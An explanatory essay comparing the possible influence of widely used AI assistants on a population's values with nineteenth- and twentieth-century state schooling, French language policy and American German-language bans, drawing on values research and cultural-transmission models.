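# How widely used AI assistants could change a population's values, compared with schools and language policy

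## How values pass from one generation to the next

Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs, values, skills and habits through learning rather than genes. Children learn first from their parents, then from teachers, friends, books and broadcasts, and what they keep shapes what the next generation learns. For about two centuries, governments have tried to steer this process by making school compulsory, rewriting textbooks and choosing the language of instruction, often with the open aim of producing a certain kind of citizen. A recent addition to these influences is the AI assistant, a general AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that people use to write, ask questions or talk through decisions. The term also covers autocomplete that runs on a language model. Hundreds of millions of people now use a small number of these assistants.

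When a school system changes a country's values, teachers whom parents did not choose teach most children roughly the same things in every district. Pupils adopt some of what they are taught, still act on it after they graduate, and after some decades make up most of the adult population. For assistants to change values in the same way, users would have to pick up priorities from them as well as wording, most users would have to shift in the same direction, and the shift would have to outlast the conversation and withstand the influence of family and friends. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold, so an experiment that establishes one does not establish the rest.

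### Values, attitudes and how researchers measure them

A value is a lasting, general priority, such as tradition or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. An attitude is a view on one issue, such as the death penalty, and is easier to change. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives obedience and honesty as examples of values, because they can matter at work, in sports, in politics and among strangers. People also rank their values by importance, and this ranking guides their choice when two values conflict.

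Survey researchers often infer values from attitudes, which is risky because one attitude can rest on several values. Schwartz's example is a short test by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs version found more of them when unemployment was high, and the prices version found more when inflation was high. Respondents were reacting to the economy, but their answers were counted as differences in values. Similarly, if a textbook or an assistant changes people's opinions on a single policy, that does not necessarily mean it changed their values.

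Schwartz's own theory has ten basic values, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others); tradition (respect for inherited customs and religion) |
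| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as achievement and power, are compatible, while opposite values conflict. For example, a person who chases novelty will tend to neglect custom. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* that openness and self-enhancement mostly concern a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence mostly concern relations with other people. Researchers call these halves of the circle personal focus and social focus.

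Schwartz's circle of values gives a rough check on any claim that a person's values have changed. If stimulation has become more important to someone, self-direction should tend to rise with it, and tradition, conformity and security should tend to fall. A jump on only one question looks more like a reaction to the wording.

Schwartz found this structure in samples from 67 countries, though the borders between the values are a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues compared the circle to the continuum of colors, divided it into 19 narrower values, and tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries. But attempts to validate the theory in Chinese samples have given inconsistent results, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*.

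Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who finds it important to be rich and wants expensive things. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The wording does not make it obvious that the survey is about values. The newest version has 57 statements for the 19 values, and it measures some values more reliably than others. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature, where 1 would mean no measurement noise.

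Scores on the questionnaire are relative. Some people rate nearly everything as important, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their raw answers. Suppose one person gives achievement a 5 and averages 4.5 over all items, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3. The second person scores higher on achievement, at 1 point above average against 0.5, despite the lower raw answer. No influence can therefore raise all of a person's values at once on this measure, because a higher score for achievement means a lower score for something else.

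All of this relies on people's reports about themselves, and people may claim values they don't act on. Schwartz responds by citing studies in which the scores match behavior, including voting, choice of university major and cooperation in games. The timing of a questionnaire also matters. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) report an experiment on people who discussed dilemmas with an assistant. They distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment, which depend on what the person has just been thinking about. A questionnaire filled in minutes after a conversation may capture only the active priorities, so researchers have to survey people again later to learn whether the ranking changed.

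Changes in individuals can add up to two different changes in a population. A shift is a change in the population's average value or attitude. Convergence, which some researchers call homogenization, is a fall in the spread between people. An influence can produce either one alone. If three people who score 2, 3 and 4 on tradition move to 3, 4 and 5, the average has shifted but the spread is the same. If they all end up at 3 instead, they have converged and the average is the same. A shift raises concerns about the direction of a society, while convergence raises concerns about its variety.

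### Parents, teachers and peers

The standard terms for who learns from whom come from *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), in which the population geneticists Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted the mathematics of genes to culture. Genes pass only from parent to child, but children can learn culture from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults such as teachers (oblique transmission), and from people of their own generation (horizontal transmission). The mix of these routes affects how fast a culture changes and how much variety it has.

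It is hard to measure each route of transmission separately, especially for peers. Friends resemble each other partly because they influence each other and partly because people choose friends who are already like them. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* concludes from earlier studies that peer influence is real, but that how much of the resemblance it explains remains unclear.

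The same article describes Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's distinction between two kinds of oblique learning. When a whole like-minded community influences each child, the models predict uniformity and long-lived traditions, because no single dissenting elder can outweigh the rest. When one teacher or celebrity reaches many learners, change can be fast, because each new figure can lead the next group of learners in a different direction. Heavy reliance on oblique learning also made populations more homogeneous in the simulations of *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, where learners often copied from the older generation.

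An AI assistant is most like the single teacher with many pupils. One model answers millions of people, and its maker can replace it within months with a model that behaves differently. A population's values could therefore change quickly, but the change would last only if successive models favored the same values.

The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, put families and society into one formula. Their population has two possible traits, and each parent has one child. The parent tries to pass on their own trait and succeeds with probability *d*. If the attempt fails, the child copies a role model, who may be a teacher or a peer, picked at random from the whole population. Let *q* be the share of the population that has the parent's trait. The probability that the child ends up with that trait is then

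P = d + (1 − d)q

With d = 0.5 and q = 0.2, half of the children take the trait directly from their parents. The other half copy a stranger, who has a one in five chance of having the trait, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and brings the total to 0.6. Parents in a minority of one fifth therefore pass their trait to three in five of their children, mostly through their own efforts.

With those numbers, the minority need not shrink, because it also gains some children of majority parents. Half of those children copy a stranger, and a fifth of those strangers belong to the minority. If parents in both groups succeed equally often, gains and losses cancel and the minority stays at one fifth. Copying people at random therefore cannot shift a population on average. A shift requires either a difference in how well the two kinds of parent transmit their values or a bias in who the role models are.

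A school system can supply that bias. Suppose a ministry hires only teachers who have the trait, and every child whose parents fail to pass on their own trait copies a teacher. With *d* still at 0.5, all the minority's children then have the trait, and so do half of the majority's. The trait's share rises from 20 percent to 60 percent in one generation, to 80 percent in the next and to 90 percent in the one after. No real school system has an effect this large, since some pupils ignore their teachers and some teachers ignore the ministry. The result also depends heavily on *d*. If parents succeeded nine times in ten, the same hiring policy would raise the share only from 20 to 28 percent in the first generation.

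Bisin and Verdier's main result concerns parents who can choose how much effort to put into passing on their values. The model assumes that parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own preferences, so each parent wants a child who shares their trait. Parents in the minority put in more effort than parents in the majority, whose children will probably learn the trait from society anyway. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because family effort replaces the influence of a society that does not share the family's values. If effort falls steadily as a group's share of the population grows, and reaches zero when everybody has the same trait, then neither trait dies out and the population settles at a stable mix. The model has only two traits and no teachers with aims of their own, but it gives a reason to expect that families will resist pressure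 from outside the home, as some later did when minority languages were banned.

### How fast a population changes

If schooling affects only the young, it can change a population's values only as fast as older people die and younger people who were raised differently take their place. Demographers and sociologists call this process cohort replacement, and it shifts the population's average even if no individual changes their mind.

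How much cultural change works this way depends on whether adults keep revising their views. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested two accounts of how a person's answers to the same question change over time. In the first, people update their views, so each answer starts from the previous one and reflects what has happened since, and changes last. In the second, each person has a settled baseline, and events move their answers away from it only temporarily. Researchers can distinguish the two by interviewing the same people three times. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they have baselines, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

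Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 items from the General Social Survey, using panels of American adults interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 items, about 40 percent, and on most items fewer than 1 percent of people made a lasting change. For example, interviewers asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview than in the first. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistakes, about half of the 257 people, 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, and the 18 or so additional people are evidence of lasting change.

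The exceptions included 22 items on which the amount of updating clearly depended on age, and on most of those young people updated more. Evidence of updating on political ideology and on whether people can be trusted disappeared after age 30. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during years when President Obama and other leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also changed a good deal in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to cohort replacement. So adults can change their views, at least on an issue that is constantly in the news and on which the people they look to have already changed theirs.

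This evidence has two limits that matter for assistants. First, the test measures how people change relative to one another, so it would miss an influence that moved every respondent the same distance in the same direction, because the equation's constant term would absorb it. A widely used assistant with one consistent lean might have roughly that effect. Second, the panels were short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites a growing body of work with longer panels, which finds that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. The safest reading is that most adults' views are mostly settled, and that the years before 30 shape them more than the years after.

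A population's average values change slowly when the change comes only from younger people replacing older ones. To compare surveys that use different scales, researchers express a difference between groups as an effect size, in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how far people spread around their average. Suppose that a new curriculum leaves its pupils 0.3 standard deviations higher on some value than the people they will replace, and that adult life lasts 60 years, so that one sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. The average then moves by 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.005 standard deviations a year, which adds up to 0.05 after ten years, 0.15 after thirty and the full 0.3 after sixty. If the value follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 puts about 56 percent of adults above the old midpoint, up from 50 percent. A researcher who surveyed the whole population after ten years could easily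 miss the effect.

The calculation assumes that none of the effect wears off once schooling ends. If half of it did, every figure would halve. Assistants reach people of 60 as well as people of 16, so they could change the average without waiting for younger generations to replace older ones. Moving every adult by 0.05 would immediately match the first decade of the new curriculum. But most of those adults are past the age at which views settle, so the change may be less likely to last than the effect of schooling. If it faded within weeks, the average would return to where it was.

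### Six levers

School systems have had six main ways to influence which values pass to the next generation. Most of them correspond to something in the models above, and each is a separate thing to look for in the history of schooling and in the use of assistants.

- Control of content: one authority decides what all the teachers teach, and so biases the role models that children copy. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is its default values, the priorities it expresses when nobody has told it to take a side.
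- Compulsion, which brings in the children of parents who object. Without it, the families with the strongest contrary values can simply stay away.
- Exposure in youth, before views settle. Cohort replacement then carries the effect through the population without further effort.
- Rewards for compliance, such as grades, university places and government jobs for those who give the approved answers. These can change what people say long before they change what people value, and perhaps without ever doing so.
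- Choice of language. The language of instruction affects which newspapers, books and neighbors a child will later understand, and therefore who else can teach them.
- Displacement of rival teachers, whether by closing church and minority schools or by filling the hours that children would otherwise spend with parents, clergy and friends. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, it can lower *d* itself.

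## State schools and national languages, 1830 to 1914

In the eighteenth century, most European children learned from parents, clergy and literate villagers. By 1914 most attended a school that the state regulated and often paid for, with a set curriculum, certified teachers and inspectors. In much of Europe and Latin America, kings and oligarchs built these systems before allowing democratic elections. Scholars disagree about why these rulers spent so much on educating children whose parents could not vote them out.

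### Why rulers built schools

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers who had lived through mass violence feared revolt. They concluded that soldiers alone could not keep order, and that schools could raise children to accept the state's authority. Her book *Raised to Obey* uses school enrollment figures for 42 countries in Europe and the Americas from 1828 onward, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025).

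In earlier work on 40 countries, Paglayan compared those that had a civil war with those that did not. Enrollment followed parallel trends in the two groups during the ten years before the wars, then diverged. In the 12 countries that fought a civil war under a nondemocratic government, primary enrollment averaged about 20 percent of children aged 5 to 14 just before the war. Twenty years later, it was 11 percentage points higher than the trend in the comparison countries would predict, an effect that did not appear after banking crises.

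Chile created a national school system after a civil war. Bills for one had failed in Congress in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 rebels from the mining province of Atacama fought the central government and at first outnumbered its troops four to one. A month after the war ended, President Manuel Montt told Congress that the disorder was rooted in popular ignorance and that Congress's most urgent task was to create a system of common schools. Congress passed a national school law the next year. The government then opened schools mainly in Atacama. It did little more in provinces where it had easily put down the revolt than in those that had stayed quiet. The new curriculum was heavily Catholic, so the schools were hardly a concession to the rebels, who had wanted the Church out of public affairs.

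Civil wars often coincide with other upheavals, so the comparison between countries cannot prove that the wars caused the expansion. The theory also fits the United States poorly. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white American men could vote before the movement for public schools began in the 1830s, and that the American Civil War did not lead to comparable school-building by the state. Paglayan's evidence is about what rulers hoped for and does not establish whether pupils became more obedient.

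*Nation-Building and Education* (Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, 2021) puts more weight on the prospect of democracy. In its model, a government decides how much to spend on making its population more alike, and the threat of democratization gives it the strongest reason to do so. A secure dictator can ignore what most people want, but one who expects to lose power to voters can try to change what they will want, so that they choose policies closer to the dictator's own. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the historical evidence, France, Japan and Britain faced this threat in the nineteenth century and introduced compulsory primary schooling relatively early, while Turkey and Thailand faced it later and introduced compulsory schooling later. Peasants often opposed compulsory schooling, so governments were probably not just meeting popular demand.

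The two theories are hard to separate by timing, because revolts and demands for the vote often came together. Their predictions about lessons differ more. Paglayan predicts that schools will teach obedience to the law, in whatever language, while nation-building theories predict that they will teach a common language and identity. Many schools did both. France's school law of 1833 was the work of François Guizot, the minister of public instruction, after two years of popular unrest. *The Mixed Messages of French Schooling* quotes a passage in which the historian Eugen Weber says that Guizot wanted elementary education to be "a guarantee of order and social stability", and that the law prescribed moral and religious instruction alongside French, arithmetic and the metric system.

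Another explanation, that industrialists needed workers who could read and speak a common language, fits the timing poorly. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, long before it industrialized, while England led the Industrial Revolution and trailed much of Europe in primary education. Industry may better explain why families accepted schooling than why governments offered it. Rivalry between states has better support, since wars between countries predict school reforms, though Guizot's law came in peacetime. Democracy explains the American case better than the European ones, because in most of Europe most children were already in school when it arrived.

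### How France taught French

At the time of the French Revolution, people in France spoke more than forty languages and dialects. In 1794 the revolutionary politician Henri Grégoire estimated that only three million of 29 million inhabitants could speak French. An official survey in 1863 still classed 8,381 of 37,510 communes, home to about a quarter of the population, as non-French-speaking. Weber, whose *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) made these figures famous, concluded that French was a foreign language to almost half of the children who would reach adulthood in the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

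Guizot's law required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school for boys. Montalbo (2021), in *State intervention, education supply and economic growth in nineteenth-century France*, calls it the French state's first coercive measure on the supply of schooling. Parents did not have to send their children, but public schools had to teach French, and teachers had to use it. Blanc and Kubo (2023), in *French*, describe how the ministry controlled what happened in class. It authorized textbooks and within three years sent out millions of them, including a million copies of a French reading primer. From 1835 state inspectors sat in on lessons and checked that teachers used only approved books.

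The state also trained and certified teachers. Each French *département*, the main unit of local administration, had to open a training college, and nobody could teach in a public school without a state certificate. Most graduates had held scholarships that required them to teach for at least ten years. By 1846, 17,000 of France's 40,000 primary teachers had attended one of these colleges. These trained teachers replaced a mixture of clergy, retired soldiers, barbers and innkeepers who had taught whatever they knew.

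Many teachers beat or shamed children who spoke the local language. They commonly used the *symbole*, an object that a teacher hung on or handed to a pupil who spoke Breton or Occitan. The pupil could usually get rid of it only by catching a classmate speaking the language, so the children policed one another. No law required the practice. Occitan speakers still call the state's campaign against their language the *vergonha*, or shame.

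Officially, only 92 of France's 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local language by 1863. Yet that year's survey found that no French was spoken in more than a fifth of communes. Even allowing for teachers who quietly explained things in the local language, thirty years of lessons in French had not made it the everyday language there.

The laws of 1881 and 1882, named after the education minister Jules Ferry, made public primary schooling free, then compulsory for boys and girls from six to thirteen, and removed religious instruction from state schools. History lessons were supposed to produce patriots. Lancereau's *For Science and Country* finds that leading academic historians of the period criticized nationalist distortions of the past but still linked history teaching with patriotism. Children also still read national legends at school, such as King Clovis's promise to God that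 he would accept baptism in return for victory in battle, which D'Auria recounts in *The Shaping of French National Identity*.

People who had learned French benefited from it as adults. From 1889 most young men served up to three years in the army, and from 1905 all who were fit served two. Officers gave orders in French, and recruits from different regions often had no other language in common. A primary school certificate helped people become postmen, railway employees or gendarmes. Teaching was an attractive career for a farmer's child, because by about 1880 teachers earned more than many craftsmen.

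### A natural experiment at 500 inhabitants

Many influences were at work, so a rise in the number of French speakers after 1833 does not show that schools caused it. Blanc and Kubo used the population threshold in Guizot's law to isolate the schools' effect. The law required a village of 510 people to open a school but not a village of 490, and the two should otherwise have been much alike.

Blanc and Kubo measured speech using a linguistic atlas of France. The researcher Edmond Edmont had traveled to 577 French municipalities between 1897 and 1901 and recorded how local people said 1,920 words and expressions. Blanc and Kubo selected 50 everyday words, such as "cat", "rain" and "hand", and counted the sounds they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the local word into the one people used just outside Paris. They divided this count by the length of the longer word, so 0 means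 identical and 1 means completely different. In a simplified example that uses spelling instead of sounds, turning *ciel* (sky) into the southern *ceu* takes two changes, deleting the *i* and replacing the *l* with a *u*. The longer word has four letters, so the distance is 0.5.

They then estimated the equation

distance = α + β × school + f(population) + error

where *school* is 1 for villages above the threshold and 0 for those below. The function *f* allows for a gradual relationship between village size and speech, so that β captures only the jump at 500 inhabitants.

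Average linguistic distance from French was around 0.5 in villages just below the population threshold and 0.4 in those just above it, a reduction of about 20 percent. About three quarters of the reduction came from differences in words and forms, and the rest from pronunciation. In one main version of the analysis, with 123 villages, the 90 percent confidence interval for the reduction ran from 11 to 34 percent, so the direction is much more certain than the size. There was no significant jump at other population thresholds. Villages on either side of the threshold were also similar in altitude, distance from Paris and distance from railways.

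Edmont recorded each village only once, but if local speech was moving toward French everywhere, the gap between villages with and without a required school gives a minimum for how fast the villages with schools changed. Suppose that both groups started at 0.6 in 1833, and that by 1900 those without a required school had fallen to 0.5 through trade and travel alone, while those with one had fallen to 0.4. The villages with schools would then have fallen by a third, although they ended only 20 percent below the others.

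It is less clear which part of Guizot's reform was responsible. Two thirds of villages near the threshold already offered some teaching before the law, though only a third had a school building. The larger change was probably in the content of lessons and in the teachers. Among small municipalities that offered teaching before the law, 63 percent taught religion, 3 percent geography and 1 percent history. Schooling may also have had an indirect effect through trade. Montalbo, using the same threshold, found that primary schooling raised municipalities' later economic growth, and richer villages may have traded more with French speakers.

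Schools had a larger effect in places with more educated elites, in *départements* where pupil numbers grew fastest, and in those with more steam power, where schooling probably paid better. Blanc and Kubo warn that these comparisons split an already small sample, but the results suggest that French spread fastest where families had something to gain from it. The 2026 version of the study, *The Making of France*, also treats demand for education as central. But France may be an unusually favorable case. Fouka (2023) lists it as a success but reports very mixed results across language and cultural policies, some of which had no measurable effect.

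Blanc and Kubo looked for signs of identity in much later records, because a change of language does not by itself show a change of values. Villages above the threshold in the 1830s were more likely to be the birthplace of someone who received a medal for resisting the German occupation in the Second World War, and less likely to be the birthplace of someone who joined organizations such as the Gestapo or the Waffen-SS. In the parts of Lorraine and Provence for which they found local results, villages above the threshold also gave 2 to 6 percentage points less support to a 1969 referendum proposal to give more power to the regions. These findings suggest a stronger attachment to the nation more than a century after the law. But medals and a single vote are indirect measures, and the findings do not show whether people came to care more about obedience, tradition or achievement.

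### Peasants into Frenchmen?

Weber's book remains the best-known account of this change. He argued that much of rural France had its own languages, measures and loyalties until about 1870, and that roads, railways, military service and schools brought it into the national culture between then and 1914. Schools were central to his explanation, but he thought they succeeded only once roads and markets had made their lessons useful to peasants.

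Critics objected that the countryside had never been so isolated. "Did the Cake of Custom Break?" (Charles Tilly, 1979) pointed to the trade, rural industry and seasonal migration that had tied villages to the wider economy long before 1870. Ted Margadant studied the rising of December 1851, when tens of thousands of people in small towns and villages took up arms to defend the republic against Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's coup. They were already taking part in national politics, and many lived in regions where few people spoke French at home. Jean-François Chanet (1996) questioned the view that schoolteachers were enemies of local culture. He showed that many teachers under the Third Republic, which began in 1870, used local history and geography to teach love of France, and that some tolerated local speech.

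The natural experiment supports part of each side's argument. Most adults whose speech Edmont recorded had left school before the Ferry laws took effect, so schools were spreading French decades before the period Weber emphasized. But even in villages with schools, local speech was still far from Parisian French in 1900, which fits Weber's view that the process finished late. Tilly and Margadant's evidence about trade and politics is compatible with both findings, since a Provençal farmer could sell wine to Paris and fight for the republic without speaking French to his children.

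### American laws aimed at migrants

In the United States, more than half of children aged 5 to 14 were already enrolled in school in the mid-nineteenth century, and enrollment was rising without compulsion. States still began to make attendance compulsory, starting with Massachusetts in 1852. Bandiera, Mohnen and colleagues (2017) propose in *Nation-Building Through Compulsory Schooling During the Age of Mass Migration* that states did so because voters wanted to reach the children of immigrants, many of whom attended church schools or none.

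They adapt a model by Alesina and Reich in which native-born voters prefer to live among people who share their values. Let *D* be the number of migrants per native-born person multiplied by the average distance between migrants' values and those of the typical native-born voter. Schooling closes a fraction λ of that distance, and compulsion costs each person *T* in taxes. A majority then supports compulsion if

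λD ≥ T

If there is one migrant for every five native-born people, the average distance between the two groups' values is 10, and schooling closes 30 percent of that distance, the benefit is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6. The law passes if it costs each taxpayer no more than the equivalent of 0.6. Laws should therefore pass earlier where there are more migrants, or where migrants' values are more distant.

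No survey recorded migrants' values, so Bandiera and colleagues used a proxy. They divided European migrants by whether their home country had compulsory schooling by 1850, as Germany, Sweden and Portugal did, assuming that state schools there had already taught civic values. They then estimated how each group's share of a state's population affected the chance that a state without a compulsory schooling law would pass one in the next decade. With a full set of controls, a one standard deviation increase in the share of migrants from countries without compulsory schooling doubled that chance. Migrants from countries with compulsory schooling had no comparable effect. The published article (Bandiera et al., 2019) reaches the same conclusion.

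If voters had mainly wanted a more skilled workforce, adult illiteracy among migrants should have led states to pass the laws earlier, but it did not. The study's division of countries is crude because it treats compulsory schooling as having taught similar civic values in Portugal and Sweden. The study explains why states passed the laws but does not measure whether migrants' values changed. Its closest evidence on effects is county data for 1890, which suggest that migrants' demand for public schools moved closer to that of native-born families once attendance became compulsory. The laws therefore probably exposed more migrant children to American civic teaching. However, enforcement was weak at first, and school districts had so much control over lessons that historians cannot easily trace what those children learned. Some states also required teaching in English, and a number later banned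 German.

### Seven decades

Governments could raise school enrollment much faster than they could change a population. Enrollment in Chile rose from about 12 to 19 percent in the decade after the government began to apply its new law. In France, the 20 percent reduction in linguistic distance took almost seven decades, from 1833 to 1900, which is roughly how long cohort replacement takes. A boy who entered one of Guizot's first schools at seven was in his seventies by the time of Edmont's survey, and almost every man younger than him had grown up with a school in the village. American states took about as long just to pass their compulsory schooling laws, from Massachusetts in 1852 to Mississippi in 1918.

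In France, the state controlled what schools taught, reached children young, chose the language of instruction and rewarded those who learned it. Schooling became compulsory only in 1882, too late to explain most of what Edmont heard. American states relied on compulsory schooling, and on drawing children away from church schools or regulating those schools. They controlled content much less tightly. The French case is the closer parallel to AI assistants, which most people also take up voluntarily because they are useful. But French schools differed from assistants in that they taught the same children for years and were backed by an army and a civil service that worked in French.

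## Language bans and backlash in the twentieth century

Before the First World War, many children of German immigrants in the American Midwest were taught partly in German. In 1917, more than two thirds of Minnesota's 308 church schools taught in both German and English. Public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis taught some pupils in German for half the day, partly to draw them away from church schools. Other Americans generally considered Germans law-abiding, patriotic and quick to assimilate.

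After the United States entered World War I in 1917, a mob in Illinois hanged a German American, Robert Prager, and Iowa prohibited German on the telephone. Between 1917 and 1923, twenty-three states barred foreign languages from elementary schools, either as the language of instruction or as a subject. Unlike most earlier language laws, these also applied to private and church schools. The Supreme Court overturned the restrictions on private schools in 1923, but most church schools did not go back to teaching in German.

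Supporters of the bans expected the children to grow up more American. But pressure can also cause a backlash, in which an institution's attempt to promote values moves people away from them.

### German Americans in four states

In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) studied what happened to these children as adults. Ohio and Indiana both passed laws in 1919 that barred German by name from elementary schools, while neighboring Michigan and Kentucky had no language laws. Fouka identified 30,987 American-born men in the 1920 census who had German-born parents and lived in counties along the borders between these states, and found 14,593 of them in the 1930 or 1940 census. The men were born between 1880 and 1916, and those born in 1903 or later were of school age under the ban.

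The estimate compares two generations in two pairs of states:

effect = (younger − older men in Ohio and Indiana) − (younger − older men in Michigan and Kentucky)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the states, as well as changes that affected a whole generation in all four.

Fouka first examined the names that the men gave their children, scoring each from 0, if no German Americans had it, to 100, if only they had it. Exposure to the ban made the names more German, by about as much as a switch from Ted to Adelbert. The effect was largest for fathers born between 1907 and 1912, who spent the most school years under the ban.

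The second outcome was marriage. Men exposed to the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. This is the weakest of the three results. Before Fouka adjusted for the number of potential German partners in each state, the estimate was that exposed men intermarried more. The younger men were also only 18 to 27 at the time of the 1930 census, and many had not yet married.

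For the third outcome, Fouka used army records to see which men volunteered between 1940 and 1942, when volunteering could mean fighting their parents' country. Volunteering rates in the two pairs of states differed by roughly 2 percentage points among men too old for the ban to have affected them, and by 9.6 points among younger men. Fouka estimates that the ban made men about 7 points less likely to volunteer, a large effect given that only 13 percent of the younger men did. The records are imperfect because some drafted men signed up as volunteers to get more choice of unit.

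The version Fouka published in 2020 reports the same three effects. All three are signs of attachment to a group, and none directly measures a value such as tradition or conformity. But naming a child and choosing a spouse are decisions with serious, lasting consequences, and the men made them years after leaving school. These choices are therefore better evidence of persistence than a questionnaire at the end of a course.

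### The ban or the war?

Wartime hostility could have had the same effects without any school law. Ferrara and Fishback (2020), in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*, measured local anti-German feeling by the number of war casualties from each county. Newspapers in counties with high casualty rates reported more anti-German slurs, and Germans left those counties in disproportionate numbers. Among the almost 150,000 German-born men in the study, those who left moved 585 miles on average. By 1920, these men were more likely to have resisted becoming citizens and to have moved down to a lower-status job.

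Fouka gives several reasons to think the ban itself had an effect. Campaigners fought to remove German from schools in Michigan as well as Ohio, and historians attribute the different outcomes largely to chance local factors. Anti-German hostility also peaked around the war years, when men born in the 1890s were at the usual age to marry, so it should have affected their marriages at least as much as those of younger men. In Ohio and Indiana, names had not been growing more German among men too old to have been affected by the ban. And the laws had no effect on volunteering among Italian Americans, who had no comparable network of schools.

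These checks make it unlikely that hostility explains everything, but four states are too few to rule it out. Hostility may have affected children more deeply than adults, and the ban was itself a public insult. A boy in Cincinnati who later named his son Adelbert could have been reacting to the loss of German lessons, to what the law implied about his family, or both. Worse schooling is a less likely explanation, since boys under the ban stayed in school slightly longer.

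Other research on English-only laws found much smaller effects. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions, the laws had very little effect on immigrant children on average, whether on their likelihood of speaking English, staying in school or serving in the army in the Second World War. The children were learning English quickly anyway. English literacy did improve among children who lived in city centers or whose parents were illiterate or not fluent in English. These results show that the laws achieved little of what their supporters wanted. They do not contradict a change of identity among Germans, because they cover many immigrant groups and mostly measure skills.

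The ban also divided German Americans. Men with two German parents gave their children more German names after exposure to it, while men with a German father and a non-German mother chose slightly less German ones, although the latter estimate is imprecise. Both groups became less likely to volunteer. The ban was meant to produce convergence, but Fouka concludes that its most consistent result was to widen the gap between the two groups.

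### How families can overcompensate

Bisin and Verdier's formula for the chance that a child takes on a parent's trait explains how a ban can backfire. Suppose that a school supplies half of what children learn outside the home, and that it teaches only the majority's trait. A child whose parents fail to pass on a minority trait then has only half the previous chance of picking it up from someone else:

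P = d + (1 − d)(0.5)q

As before, *d* is the parents' chance of success and *q* is the share of the population with their trait. If q = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the school's teaching reduces P from 0.60 to 0.55. If the parents then work harder and raise *d* to 0.6, P becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.64, which is higher than before the school intervened. Raising *d* to about 0.56 would have cancelled the school's effect.

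Carvalho, Koyama and Williams (2024), in *Resisting Education*, work out how much harder parents would try. They replace the 0.5 in the formula with 1 − *s*, where *s* is the school's chance of passing on the majority trait to a child whose parents have failed to pass on theirs. Parents gain Δ, a number between 0 and 1, if the child shares their trait, and their effort costs them *d*²/2. Their best choice is then

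d = Δ[1 − (1 − s)q]

The part in square brackets is the risk that the child ends up with the other trait if the parents fail. A stronger push from the school raises this risk, so parents respond with more effort. In the example, parents who start at d = 0.5 have a Δ of 0.625. When *s* rises from 0 to 0.5, their best response is to raise *d* to about 0.56, which takes P to 0.606, almost exactly where it began. This response alone doesn't explain a rise to 0.64. Fouka suggests that the rest comes from other children and families who are also resisting, because each family's effort is worth more when its children have like-minded friends.

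Parents who care more about the trait produce a clear backlash even without this help. If Δ is 0.9, the same push from the school raises P from 0.776 to 0.829, but if Δ is 0.5, it lowers P from 0.52 to 0.505. In this model, slightly more pressure reduces transmission in families that succeed less than half the time (d < 0.5) and increases it in families that succeed more often.

Two patterns in Fouka's data fit this account. The effect on names was larger in counties with fewer Germans, where Bisin and Verdier's model predicts more effort from parents, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to schooling in German. In later slides, Fouka presents figures on Sunday school attendance and church services in German as direct evidence that families and churches made up for what the schools had dropped. However, nobody can observe Δ, the strength of feeling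 in the model, so the model can fit many outcomes after the fact.

Carvalho and colleagues call this kind of compensation "tuning out". They also consider families that give up schooling to avoid its cultural content ("dropping out") and communities that change the curriculum or set up their own schools ("turning out"). In their model, dropping out only slows the disappearance of a minority trait, while tuning out prevents it, however strongly the school promotes the majority culture.

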